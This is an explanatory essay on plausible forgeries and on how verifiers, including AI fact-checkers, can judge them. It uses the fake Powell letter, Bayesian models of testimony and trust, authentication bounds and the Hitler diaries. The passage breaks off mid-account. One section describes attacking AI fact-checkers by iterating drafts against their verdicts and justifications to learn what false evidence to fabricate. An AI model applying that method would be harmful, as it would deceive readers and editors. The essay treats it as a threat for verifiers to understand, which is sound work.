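# Fabrications made to be plausible, and what AI fact-checkers can learn from content alone

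## What a verifier can check: content, expectation and origin

A plausible fabrication is a false item, such as a letter or a leaked report, whose maker chose its content to match what the intended verifier already expects. The verifier may be an editor, an archivist or a court, and today is often an AI fact-checker. An item looks credible to a careful reader when it agrees with what they already believe, so a forger who knows those beliefs can make a fabrication look credible by matching them.

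On July 22, 2025, a post on X shared a fake resignation letter to President Trump, signed with the name of Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Powell had not resigned, but the letter read like a central banker's. Lead Stories' *Jerome Powell Did NOT Write a July 22 Federal Reserve Resignation Letter* (2025) reproduces the full text, which announces a resignation effective that evening, praises the staff and wishes a successor well in "fostering maximum employment and price stability", the bank's stock phrase for its mandate. The timing was plausible too, because calls for Powell's resignation were growing as he and Trump feuded over interest rates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mike Lee deletes post celebrating fake Powell resignation letter*. Senator Mike Lee of Utah shared the letter with the caption "Powell's out!" and then took it down. Banking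 Dive reported that he had realized "I hadn't seen it anywhere else".

Fact-checkers at Lead Stories found a Federal Reserve seal with garbled lettering in the image, often a mark of AI image generators. They also searched the news and found no report of a resignation, and the Federal Reserve's website had no announcement and still listed Powell as chair. Inspecting the seal is a content check, a test of the item alone: its facts, style, format, pixels or materials. Checking the website bears on provenance, the evidence of where an item came from and who has held it since, because a real resignation letter from the chair would have left a trace there. The forger could have fixed the seal by pasting in a downloaded copy of the real one, but no change to the image would have put an announcement on the Federal Reserve's website.

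### Authentic and true

Powell did not write the letter and had not resigned, so the letter's authenticity and its truth are easy to confuse. An item is authentic if it is what it purports to be, whether or not its content is true.

The archivist Luciana Duranti gives an example of each without the other. As Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*, explains, a birth certificate on which a clerk has accidentally entered the wrong date is still a real certificate from the registry, though the date on it is false. Medieval landowners supply the opposite case. Fires and invasions destroyed many of their charters, and without a document the rights it recorded counted as non-existent, so owners wrote replacements with the same information and counterfeited the signatures and seals. The replacements were forgeries and what they stated was true. (Duranti's own word for being what one purports to be is "genuine".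 She keeps "authentic" for a document that carries all the required marks, which a good forger can also supply.)

Whether a memo's claims are true and who wrote it are separate questions that need different evidence. Confirming every checkable fact in the memo reveals little about who wrote it, since a forger can look up the same facts. Yet the confirmed facts tend to make the memo look real, and this makes readers more likely to believe its one new claim, which is usually the claim the forger cares about.

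People have long abused evidence of origin as well. Duranti writes that in the ancient world a document owed its authenticity to the place that kept it, such as a temple or a public archive, and that people eventually began to deposit forgeries there. Modern archival science ties authenticity to unbroken custody, according to a workshop presentation from ANRI (2021), Indonesia's national archives. A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held an item from its making to the present. A forged charter in a temple doesn't have one, because its record is complete only from the day it was deposited.

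### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far should a good likeness move a verifier? The standard answer comes from Bayes' rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out in several equivalent forms. The most convenient one uses odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

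The prior is the probability a verifier gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and it sets the starting odds. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* illustrates it with a case from the legal scholar Richard Lempert. The blood at a crime scene is type A, as is the blood of the accused and of half the suspect population. A match is certain if the accused is guilty and has a probability of one half if the accused is innocent, so the factor is 2. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a factor of 1 and does not change the odds.

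Suppose an editor receives a letter signed with an official's name from an unknown sender, and one such letter in five is real, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The letter sounds exactly like the official. If nine in ten real letters would sound that way and three in ten fakes would, the Bayes factor is 3, the odds rise to 3 to 4, and the probability that the letter is real rises from 20% to about 43%. If forgers have read the official's speeches and nine in ten fakes also sound right, the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 20%. The two cases differ only in how people make fakes. Suppose that in this second case the editor calls the official's press office, which would confirm 95 in 100 real letters and mistakenly confirm 1 in 100 fakes. A confirmation then has a factor of 95 and raises the probability to 96%.

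Expectations about events enter this calculation through the prior. If an editor already thought the official was likely to resign, that belief is included in the prior for the claim that the official has resigned. An editor who also treats the letter's agreement with the belief as evidence counts the belief twice.

A source's track record also matters. Channel reliability, written r, is the share of a source's reports that are true. A press office whose statements hold up 99 times in 100 has an r of 0.99, while an anonymous account might have an r of 0.2. Archivists use a related idea. InterPARES (2004), a research project on electronic records, defines reliability as the trustworthiness of a record's content and assesses it partly from the author's competence and the controls on the record's creation. A verifier uses provenance to determine whose r to apply, and a forged letterhead is meant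 to make the verifier apply another source's r.

### Inside an automated fact-checker

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline. The system picks out a claim worth checking, then searches a collection of documents or the web for relevant passages. It compares the claim with those passages and assigns a verdict, typically "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Some systems add a written justification. The shared tasks behind *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) include a step that looks for an existing fact-check of the same claim before any new search. Where a large language model runs the whole process, as in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), the model splits a complex claim into sub-claims and then gathers evidence on them.

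Given the Powell letter, such a system would probably extract the claim that Powell resigned on July 22, search for reports of it, and find none. That would have worked well here. But extracting only that claim replaces the question of whether the letter is authentic with the question of whether Powell resigned. The system would check authenticity only if it also extracted the claim that Powell wrote the letter.

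Expectations enter the pipeline by two routes, and training is the less visible one. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, gave five open-weight models claims without evidence and had them answer "supports" or "refutes". On a set of climate claims, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, released in 2024, was right 83% of the time. With the correct evidence in the prompt, it was right 84% of the time. The researchers concede that some of the 83% may come from memory of the test itself, since the datasets are older than the models. Even so, a user who saw only the verdicts with evidence attached could easily attribute to the evidence accuracy that the model already had from training.

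A fact-checker can also search for evidence. The search returns what other people have published, ranked by its resemblance to the claim, so the verdict reflects the gaps and slants of that collection. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine systems and baselines on four datasets. In the hardest search, which matched social-media posts about climate to a collection of 394,269 scientific abstracts, the best retriever put only 26% of the relevant documents among its top twenty results. Adding retrieved passages there lowered the language models' accuracy, and the best score, 62%, went to a model that read only the claim. (The wording of claims in that dataset seems to give away some of the answers, which inflates the score of any model that reads only the claim.) Replacing the retrieved passages with evidence chosen by human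 annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. Good evidence therefore helps a great deal, but a fact-checker that searches still relies on its own expectations and adds a second set from the collection, which outsiders can influence by publishing documents for the search to find.

A system built on a language model combines what the model learned with what the search returned and produces a single label, so there is no separate figure for the prior to inspect. The written justification may not help, because a model can write it after the verdict is reached. The system in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* is designed to work this way. Its model receives the human fact-checkers' verdict at the start and writes an article that leads up to it.

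### How a forger learns what a verifier expects

Much of what a forger needs is public. In January 2026 a Reddit post, supposedly by a software engineer, accused an unnamed food-delivery company of giving its drivers a "desperation score" and withholding well-paid orders from the most desperate. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* reports that Casey Newton, the technology newsletter's founder, contacted the poster and received a picture of an Uber Eats badge and an 18-page "confidential" technical paper. The paper fooled him at first. The accusations drew on real history, including DoorDash's taking of drivers' tips and Greyball, Uber's old tool for hiding from regulators, and the paper mentioned "Greyballing". They also suited Newton's interests. He calls the story "the exact sort of story Platformer was built to cover", which anyone who reads the newsletter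 could know.

The paper did not fool a former engineer at a ride-sharing company, who told Newton that such companies write up experiments in narrow documents and do not put sinister plans in writing. Plausibility depends on what the reader knows, and this paper fitted what a reporter knew but not what an insider knew. The badge failed a different test when Google's Gemini detected the hidden watermark that Google's image tools embed. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source said goodbye. DoorDash also denied everything, and Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) quotes an executive calling the story "antithetical to how DoorDash operates". The denial is weak evidence by itself, with a Bayes factor close to 1, because a guilty company would very likely have issued one too.

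Newton adds that for most of his career such a paper would have seemed credible, largely because it would have taken so long to make. Elaborate fakes were rare because they took so much work, so elaborateness was good evidence that a document was real, but a language model can write the 18 pages in minutes.

Public figures leave enough of a record for a forger to copy how they speak. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, took questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time*, had ChatGPT answer in the name of the actual panellists, and showed real and invented answers to 948 people in Britain. Participants rated the invented answers more authentic than the real ones, by 0.66 standard deviations when they saw one answer at a time and by 0.22 when they saw both together. They rated with some care, since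 they gave real answers lower ratings when the researchers attributed them to a random speaker. Part of the gap may be due to polish, because the panellists were speaking live on television and the model was not. But participants judged that about half of the invented answers differed in content from what the person had really said, and this had no noticeable effect on how authentic they found them.

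Software is harder to fool than readers are, at least with simple methods. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, imitate 100 Amazon reviewers from samples of their writing, and scored each imitation by its distance from the reviewer's own style. Most models did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, largely by copying whole sentences from the samples. Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, likewise found that a classifier with only eight features could distinguish imitations of Trump and Obama from the originals, though the imitations came from older models that were given no samples in the prompt. In both studies, the models made one attempt and did not use the test to improve it. More strategic attacks do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which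 impersonations got past authorship-checking software in up to 78% of attempts.

A forger can submit drafts to an AI verifier and use its verdicts to revise them. Most of the attacks on claims that Liu and colleagues survey need only "black-box" access, in which the attacker submits text and reads the verdict without seeing inside the model. Some attackers also use the written justifications to decide what false evidence to write. For example, if the justification for a "refuted" verdict notes that no local newspaper mentions the event, the forger knows to fabricate local newspaper coverage. An editor would become suspicious after receiving a few drafts of the same letter, but a public chatbot that keeps no record across accounts can't connect drafts submitted from different accounts.

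### Two errors

A verifier can accept a plausible fake, as Lee briefly did, or reject an implausible truth. If Powell really had resigned that evening with no warning, the first report would have looked much like a hoax. Demanding more evidence before accepting anything reduces the first error but increases the second. Relying more on fit with expectations increases both errors when forgers are active, because the verifier accepts more plausible fakes and rejects more surprising truths.

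Two models that Bernardelle and colleagues tested without evidence had similar overall accuracy but made very different errors. On HOVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, Llama-3.1-70B correctly classified 88% of the false claims but only 29% of the true ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, correctly classified 38% of the false claims and 75% of the true ones. Overall accuracy was 58% for Llama and 53% for Qwen, and both reached 63% with the correct evidence. Nobody had tailored these claims to either model. A forger who could choose the verifier would pick Qwen because it missed more false claims, while Llama would probably reject a strange but true story.

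Experts, too, have long made the mistake of rejecting genuine documents. In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel van Papenbroeck published rigorous principles for judging old parchments, applied them to a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I, and wrongly declared it a forgery. Duranti writes that the verdict discredited all the charters of Dagobert's dynasty, most of which were kept in the monastery of Saint-Denis. Six years later, the Benedictine Jean Mabillon answered with a treatise that compared the ink, script, formulas and seals of about two hundred documents.

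## When the liar chooses the claim: Bayesian analysis and its limits

To apply Bayes' rule to a report, a verifier has to estimate how likely the source would be to make the same report if its claim were false. This depends on which mistakes the source tends to make if it is honest but careless, and on which lies it would choose to tell if it is lying. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied both cases about two hundred years ago, using examples of witnesses who describe a draw from an urn, and these examples apply to forged documents with little change.

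### Laplace's witnesses

An urn holds 1,000 numbered tickets. Someone draws one, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that it was number 79. In *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of his treatise on probability, Laplace showed that if the witness saw the ticket correctly, the announcement is 90% likely to be true, even though the prior probability of 79 was only 1 in 1,000. The announcement is exactly as credible as the witness, however many tickets there are.

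Counting shows why. In a million drawings, number 79 comes out 1,000 times, and the witness truthfully announces it 900 times. In the other 999,000 drawings the witness lies 99,900 times, but those lies are spread evenly across 999 false numbers, so only 100 of them name 79. The witness is therefore truthful in 900 of the 1,000 announcements of 79.

Laplace next considers an urn with 999 black balls and one white ball, and the same witness announces that the white ball was drawn. The prior is again 1 in 1,000, and in a million drawings there are again 900 true announcements. But a witness who has seen a black ball and wants to lie can only say "white", so all 99,900 lies are now announcements of white. The probability that the white ball was drawn is 900 in 100,800, or 0.9%.

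Laplace concluded that witnesses are less believable when they report extraordinary facts. Yet drawing the white ball is no more improbable than drawing ticket 79. The announcement of white is less credible because false announcements of white are 999 times more common than false announcements of 79. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (Palonen, 2016) recounts how the philosopher John Earman made the same point about lotteries. If a witness says that John Doe won, the verifier needs to know both how often such witnesses are wrong and how likely a mistaken witness was to name John Doe, out of everyone who bought a ticket.

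All this assumes that a lying witness has no favorite number. Laplace acknowledged that a witness may have a motive for naming a particular number, and thought such motives very difficult to put into a formula, but he worked one example for general readers. Suppose the witness has a large stake on number 79 and would name it in one lie out of nine. The false announcements of 79 then rise from 100 to 11,100 in a million drawings, and the probability that 79 was drawn falls from 90% to 7.5%. Laplace also saw that this stake would make the witness more inclined to tell the truth when 79 was drawn. Even if the witness then always told the truth, the probability would reach only 8.3%.

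### How a source spreads its errors

The general formula needs four quantities. Let v be the claim that the source reports, and let y stand for any claim that might be the true one. The prior for y is q(y). The formula takes the source's channel reliability, r, to be the same whichever claim is true. The last quantity is the error distribution, n(v given y): when y is true and the source reports something false, this is the probability that the false report is v. Then

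odds that v is true = q(v) × r ÷ [sum over every y other than v of q(y) × (1 − r) × n(v given y)]

The numerator is the probability that v is true and the source reports it. The denominator adds up all the ways in which something else is true and the source reports v anyway. (The rule that Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give for an ideal reasoner is equivalent.)

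With 1,000 possible claims and evenly spread errors, n(v given y) is 1/999 for every y. For a forger who always claims v, it is 1. The table gives the probability that v is true given the report, for an implausible and a plausible claim and for two levels of reliability.

| Prior of v | Reliability r | Errors spread evenly | Forger always pushes v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 99.96% | 69% |
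| 0.001 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 20% |

The top row reproduces Laplace's tickets and his white ball. The bottom row is the dangerous one for a fact-checker. An anonymous account that is right half the time reports a claim the fact-checker already thinks is 20% likely. If the account's errors are scattered at random, the report makes the claim nearly certain, because a random error would hardly ever produce this particular claim. If the false half comes from a forger pushing this claim, the account has the same track record, but its report leaves the probability at 20%.

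When n(v given y) is 1 for every y, the sum in the denominator simplifies to (1 − q(v)) × (1 − r), and the formula becomes

odds that v is true = [q(v) ÷ (1 − q(v))] × [r ÷ (1 − r)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, so the Bayes factor is r/(1 − r). It is 9 when r is 0.9 and 1 when r is 0.5, and it doesn't depend on any property of the claim. A plausible claim is still more probable than an implausible one after the report, 69% against 0.9%, but the whole difference comes from their prior odds.

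The formula assumes that when v is true, the source reports it only a fraction r of the time and otherwise says something false. A forger determined to spread v would report it whether or not it was true. If r now means the share of occasions on which the channel is honest, the Bayes factor becomes 1/(1 − r), which still depends only on the channel. The factor is then 10 instead of 9 for r = 0.9, and 2 instead of 1 for r = 0.5, which raises the 20% in the bottom row to 33%.

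The verifier usually does not know which claim a forger wants to push, only that forgers prefer lies that people will believe. Suppose one claim, the favorite, has a prior of 20%, 800 others have a prior of 0.1% each, and forgers choose each false claim in proportion to its prior. With r at 0.9, the favorite is 92% likely to be true if reported, and any other claim is 90% likely. These probabilities are close, even though the favorite started out 200 times more probable, because forgers also fake it about 200 times as often. So when liars stick to plausible lies, a surprising report from a decent source deserves nearly as much belief as an expected one.

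Palonen also defends surprising reports, but with a different argument. His model has many reports of a common event and one report of an uncommon event. It assumes we don't know beforehand how often the uncommon event happens, and know only that witnesses err at most 20% of the time. As reports of the common event accumulate, the probability that the uncommon event happened, given the one report of it, approaches 50%. A long uniform record is evidence that the uncommon event is rare, but also that witnesses seldom make mistakes, since careless witnesses would have produced some false reports of it by now. Even if three earlier reports of the uncommon event are known to be false, the probability is still roughly 20% when the record is long. Palonen assumes that a false report of the uncommon event is as likely as a false report of the common one. This is reasonable for a laboratory instrument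 but not for hoaxers, who may have good reason to invent the uncommon event.

A second report helps only if the same liar did not supply both. In the ticket-urn example, Laplace found that agreement between two witnesses is very strong evidence, because two liars would rarely name the same false number. He found it much weaker if the liars could hear one another. With two witnesses who are each right nine times in ten, the probability of ticket 79 rises above 99.99%. If each source is separately liable to assert v, the probability of the implausible claim in the table reaches only 7.5%. If one forger feeds both sources, so that they are right or wrong together, the second report leaves the probability at 0.9%.

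### When a document fits too well

Judging whether a document is authentic requires a separate calculation, which compares the hypothesis that it is authentic with the hypothesis that someone forged it. Suppose that 90% of the letters a dealer offers to an archive are authentic, so the prior odds are 9 to 1. One letter contains exactly what historians had hoped to find. It settles a disputed date, names the suspected go-between and contradicts nothing already known. Perhaps 1% of authentic letters fit this well, since real correspondents mostly wrote about other things and got some of their facts wrong. Forgers read the same historians, and perhaps 50% of their letters fit this well. The Bayes factor is 0.01 divided by 0.5, or 1/50. The odds fall from 9 to 0.18, and the probability that the letter is authentic falls from 90% to 15%.

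So a perfect fit can count against an item, but only if it is rare among authentic items. Since at most 100% of forgeries can have a given feature, the Bayes factor for that feature can't be lower than the share of authentic items that have it. If 99% of an office's real letters carry the right letterhead, then a right letterhead can lower the odds of authenticity by at most 1%. Suspicion makes sense only when the fit is better than real documents usually show, and the verifier needs a good sample of real documents to judge that. Forgers who learn that archivists distrust perfect letters can also adapt by adding a harmless mistake or a dull paragraph about the weather. Fewer forgeries then fit perfectly, so imperfections are no longer reassuring.

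The letter's claim can become more credible even as the letter looks more and more like a fake. Suppose the historians gave the go-between story a prior probability of 20%. Suppose also that an authentic letter would prove the story true, and that a forger would have written the same thing whether or not it was true. If the letter, once it arrives, has a 15% chance of being authentic, the probability of the story is 15% plus 20% of the remaining 85%, or 32%. If a laboratory then proves the letter a forgery, the probability returns to 20%, not to zero.

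### Trust that comes from agreement

These calculations assume that r is known, but often it isn't. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, distinguish two methods of estimating it. The outcome-based method compares a source's past reports with what turned out to be true. Manufacturers can do this for a pregnancy test, because it eventually becomes clear who was pregnant. The other method, belief-based updating, needs no known outcomes. The verifier judges a source by how well its reports agree with what the verifier already believes. For example, someone who doubts that vaccines cause autism will probably consider an acquaintance a little less reliable after seeing them post that vaccines do.

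People do this without prompting. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants short claims from sources of high or low apparent reliability. In one scenario, a clinical nurse specialist recommended either plenty to drink or Valium for a severe cough. An expected claim raised participants' opinion of the source, and an unexpected one lowered it. The source's apparent reliability also affected how much they believed the claim.

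Two Bayesian models make the idea precise. In the model of the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, which asserts the claim with a fixed probability a whether or not it is true. The verifier starts with a degree of trust, the probability that the source is the reliable kind, and a prior P(H) for the claim H. A reliable source asserts H only if H is true, which has probability P(H), so after the source has asserted H,

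odds that the source is reliable = previous odds × P(H) ÷ a

When a has its usual value of one half, any claim that the verifier thinks more likely than not increases trust in the source. If trust starts at 50%, a claim with a prior of 90% raises it to 64%, and a claim with a prior of 10% lowers it to 17%. The report still raises the probability of the surprising claim from 10% to 25%. But a source that reports a surprising truth loses trust, and regains it only if someone later confirms the claim.

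Erik Olsson's model, developed with Staffan Angere, allows every degree of reliability from 0 to 1. A source at 0 is anti-reliable. It always asserts the opposite of the truth, so a verifier who knew this could learn as much from it as from an honest source. The verifier holds a probability distribution over the degrees of reliability. After each report, the verifier shifts the distribution toward higher reliability if the report agreed with the verifier's belief and toward lower reliability if it did not. At the same time, the verifier revises the belief, using the average of the distribution as the source's reliability.

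Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to test how well such strategies work, and Merdes and colleagues later extended the comparison to both models. Each simulated agent received ten reports from one source about a single true-or-false claim. It began with no view on the claim and mild trust in the source, about two thirds. The source's true reliability and how often the claim was true each ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and the researchers ran each combination 1,000 times. For comparison, another agent kept its trust fixed at two thirds.

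On average, both kinds of agent that updated their trust ended up about as far from the truth as the agent that never did. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) report in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* that Olsson's agents did slightly worse than the fixed-trust agent when the source was much better than chance. None of the agents could detect a consistent liar. An agent that starts with mild trust believes the first false report a little. The second report agrees with that new belief, so the agent trusts the liar more. Olsson's model can represent a consistent liar, but in these runs the agents had no independent information that would have led them to conclude the source was one.

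When Merdes and colleagues gave the agents prior knowledge of how often claims of this kind were true, Olsson's agent estimated reliability much better and coped better with sources that were usually wrong. But its beliefs were badly mistaken under many conditions. When the claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, the agent relied so heavily on its prior knowledge that it almost ignored the reports, and it did worse than the fixed-trust agent even with a very reliable source.

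The simulated agents also took a shortcut by treating belief and trust as independent after updating them on each report, although a report about a claim makes the two dependent. The order of the reports therefore affects the agent's final belief and trust. An exact Bayesian would keep every report and recalculate from the original priors each time. Merdes and colleagues think this is unrealistic for real agents, and argue that it also makes the final belief permanently dependent on how much the agent initially trusted the source.

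Revising trust causes further problems in groups. von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents who shared their conclusions and revised their trust in one another. With sources that were right 66% of the time, these agents at first approached the truth faster than agents with fixed trust, but the fixed-trust agents later overtook them. In some runs, the trust-updating group split into two stable camps with opposite beliefs. Each camp had come to regard the other as anti-reliable, meaning more often wrong than right, so contrary reports strengthened its own view. This happened even though no agent lied or had a motive to believe anything in particular.

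### How a forger earns trust and spends it

A verifier that trusts whoever agrees with it is easy to exploit, and the Bovens and Hartmann formula shows how quickly its trust can grow. Suppose it starts with 50% trust in a forger, who sends it reports on unrelated subjects, each of which it already considers 90% likely to be true. Each report multiplies the odds that the forger is reliable by 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8, so trust reaches 95% after five reports and 99.7% after ten. Nobody has checked any of the reports, and some may be false, since claims the verifier considers 90% likely are presumably wrong about one time in ten.

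The forger then reports a claim that the verifier thinks is only 5% likely. From a source with 50% trust, the report would raise the claim's probability to 14%. After the five plausible reports, it raises the probability to 67%, and after ten, to 97%. The implausible claim also lowers the verifier's trust in the forger. After five plausible reports, trust falls from 95% to 65%, but four more plausible reports bring it back to 95%.

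Two of the model's assumptions fail here. First, it treats reliability as a fixed property of the source, so that good behavior on small matters predicts good behavior on large ones, but a forger can be accurate for as long as accuracy is useful. Second, it assumes that an unreliable source asserts things at random. Forgers choose what the verifier wants to hear, so a fake source is very likely to produce a plausible report, and a should be close to 1. With a at 1, each plausible report multiplies the odds of reliability by 0.9, and ten of them lower trust from 50% to 26%. As with the perfectly fitting letter, agreement is evidence of reliability only if unreliable sources would agree with the verifier less often than reliable ones.

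Belief-based updating is still reasonable in many ordinary situations. A thermometer that reads 40°C in a snowstorm is probably broken. Its errors do not depend on what the person reading it expects, and that person has good independent evidence that it is cold. When both conditions hold, disagreement is a sign of error. It is also sensible to check the source after an implausible report and replace the guess with the result. But the verifier should not let trust earned through unchecked agreement support an important claim that nobody has confirmed. Ten correct forecasts of events that nobody could have known in advance justify much more trust than ten statements that the verifier already believed.

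### What inspection alone cannot do

Cryptographers have studied an idealized form of the question of whether a sufficiently careful verifier could avoid these problems by examining each item more closely. Simmons (1985), in *Authentication Theory/Coding Theory*, describes a sender who wants to tell a distant receiver about the state of something, and an opponent who can send their own messages or intercept and replace real ones. Following a standard principle of cryptography, Simmons assumes that the opponent knows the whole system, including every rule for turning meanings into messages, except perhaps which rule the sender and receiver have secretly agreed to use.

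Simmons's smallest example has two possible meanings and four possible messages. Each of four rules makes two of the messages acceptable, and each message is acceptable under exactly two of the rules. An impostor who doesn't know today's rule therefore has a one in two chance of sending a message that the receiver accepts. He proves that, in general, the impostor's chance of success is at least the number of meanings divided by the number of messages. To reduce that chance to one in a million, the system needs at least a million possible messages for every meaning, nearly all of them invalid on any given day. If there is no secret rule, the impostor can pick a message that the receiver will accept.

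Maurer (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Cryptography*, gives the bound in terms of information:

probability that an impostor succeeds ≥ 2^(−I(C;K))

C is the message as sent, K is the secret key that the sender and receiver share, and I(C;K) is the mutual information between C and K, the number of bits by which seeing the message reduces uncertainty about the key. If a message carries 20 bits of information about the key, an impostor's chance of success can be as low as about one in a million. If there is no key, I(C;K) is zero and the bound is 2^0 = 1, so an impostor who plays optimally always succeeds, though a clumsy one may still fail.

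The same reasoning applies to an editor deciding whether a letter is real. If a forger can produce letters with exactly the same distribution of content, style and materials as real ones, any test of the letter alone will accept forged letters exactly as often as real ones. A test that never rejects a real letter therefore never rejects a forgery, and a stricter test rejects real letters as often as forged ones.

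A secret in this sense can be any private shared knowledge, not only a cryptographic key. If the editor had dinner with the supposed author last Tuesday, and a real letter would mention what they discussed, a forger has to make the letter match something only the two of them know. Maurer states a similar condition for two parties who try to agree on a secret key over a channel that an opponent can tamper with. They cannot do it if the opponent can produce data that have the same statistical relationship to one party's private data as the other party's data do. A forger who learned about the dinner conversation from the editor's e-mail meets that condition.

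These bounds apply to an opponent with unlimited computing power. Digital signatures avoid them by relying on a calculation that no forger can carry out in practice. Maurer notes that all practical security of this kind rests on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard. The receiver also has to know that the key belongs to the supposed sender, and cannot learn this by inspecting the message.

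### Imperfect forgers

Real forgers rarely copy the genuine distribution exactly, and a second bound shows how much their imperfections help a verifier. The bound uses the total variation distance, TV, which measures how different forged items are from genuine ones. TV is the largest difference that any test can achieve between the share of forged items it flags as suspect and the share of genuine items it flags. It is 0 if the two kinds of item have the same distribution and 1 if some test could always tell them apart.

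Detectors usually give each item a suspicion score. A common measure of their quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1. For any detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At any threshold, the share of fakes the detector catches is at most the share of genuine items it wrongly flags (the false-alarm rate) plus TV, and it cannot exceed 1. The AUROC is the average share of fakes caught as the false-alarm rate runs evenly from 0 to 1. Averaging the smaller of 1 and the false-alarm rate plus TV over that range therefore gives the bound.

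If TV is 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.595, which is not much better than guessing. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine items can catch at most 11% of the fakes. A detector can reach an AUROC of exactly 0.595 if, for example, a tenth of the fakes contain a giveaway that no genuine item has, such as a typeface invented after the supposed date, a tenth of the genuine items have a feature that no forger manages to copy, and the rest look alike. A detector that checks for both signs can classify the items that show one of them with certainty, but can only guess about the others.

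So a detector with a low ceiling on average performance can still catch some forgeries with certainty, and a forger's risk of being caught grows with each item. If each forged letter independently has a one in ten chance of containing a giveaway, a single letter will probably pass, but a batch of twenty has an 88% chance of containing at least one. Forgers also have to work from incomplete samples. Most of the imitation Amazon reviews in Gupta and Ishihara's tests, for example, probably had a TV well above 0.1. But the bound describes the best detector anyone could build with full knowledge of how both genuine and forged items vary. The builder of an actual detector knows only past forgeries, so the detector may do much worse, particularly against a forger who can test drafts on it and discard the ones it flags.

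TV also depends on what the verifier looks at. Suppose a forger's letters were so good that their text and paper gave a TV of 0.1. The editor's call to the press office in the earlier example would alone raise it to at least 0.94, which is the 95% of real letters that the office would confirm minus the 1% of fakes it would confirm. This assumes that the editor found the phone number somewhere other than on the letter.

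## The Hitler diaries, 1983: forgeries compared with other forgeries

On April 22, 1983, the West German magazine *Stern* announced that it had Adolf Hitler's diaries, about sixty handwritten volumes. Dawn reports that the magazine had paid 9.3 million marks (nearly $4 million) for them. Three handwriting experts had examined documents from the same hoard and concluded that Hitler wrote them. Two weeks after *Stern*'s announcement, the West German government announced that the diaries were forgeries. Some of the samples that two of the experts had used for comparison were by the same forger.

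### How Konrad Kujau made the diaries

Kujau dealt in Nazi memorabilia in Stuttgart, much of it smuggled out of East Germany. *Selling Hitler*, Harris's history based on interviews, trial evidence and *Stern*'s internal inquiry, describes how Kujau attached forged certificates to ordinary objects. One note, supposedly signed by Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess, said that Hitler had worn a particular helmet in 1917. Kujau then moved on to forging whole documents and paintings. His best customer, an industrialist named Fritz Stiefel, spent about 250,000 marks over six years, buying 160 "Hitler" pictures and 80 manuscripts.

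Kujau said he wrote the first diary in 1978. He copied a chronology of Hitler's days from a Nazi Party yearbook into a school notebook, imitating Hitler's handwriting. He stuck plastic initials on the cover, but they read "FH" because he had misread the Gothic letters. According to DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries*, before the notebook was declared genuine, Stiefel compared it with his other Hitler manuscripts, which Kujau had also supplied.

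The forgeries also got into scholarship. Eberhard Jäckel, a historian in Stuttgart, included 76 of Kujau's fakes, all privately owned, in his 1980 edition of Hitler's early writings. Another historian then noticed that a poem Hitler had supposedly written in 1916 came from a book published in 1936, whose author had been ten years old in 1916. The poem had come with a letter of authentication on Nazi Party stationery. Dozens of other pieces had similar letters, so Jäckel had to assume that they were all forged. Until then, a scholar who checked a new find against his edition could have been comparing one Kujau forgery with another.

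Gerd Heidemann, a *Stern* reporter who collected Nazi relics, saw Stiefel's diary in early 1980 and met Kujau a year later. Kujau said his brother, an East German general, could smuggle out more volumes. In February 1981, managers at *Stern*'s parent company agreed to buy 27 volumes at 85,000 marks each, and to postpone all tests until they had the full set, since a leak might endanger the general. The price per volume later rose to 200,000 marks, and the number of volumes more than doubled. Harris thinks Heidemann probably kept much of the money. Heidemann was the only person at *Stern* who dealt with the supplier, and his contract promised him a share of the proceeds from publication.

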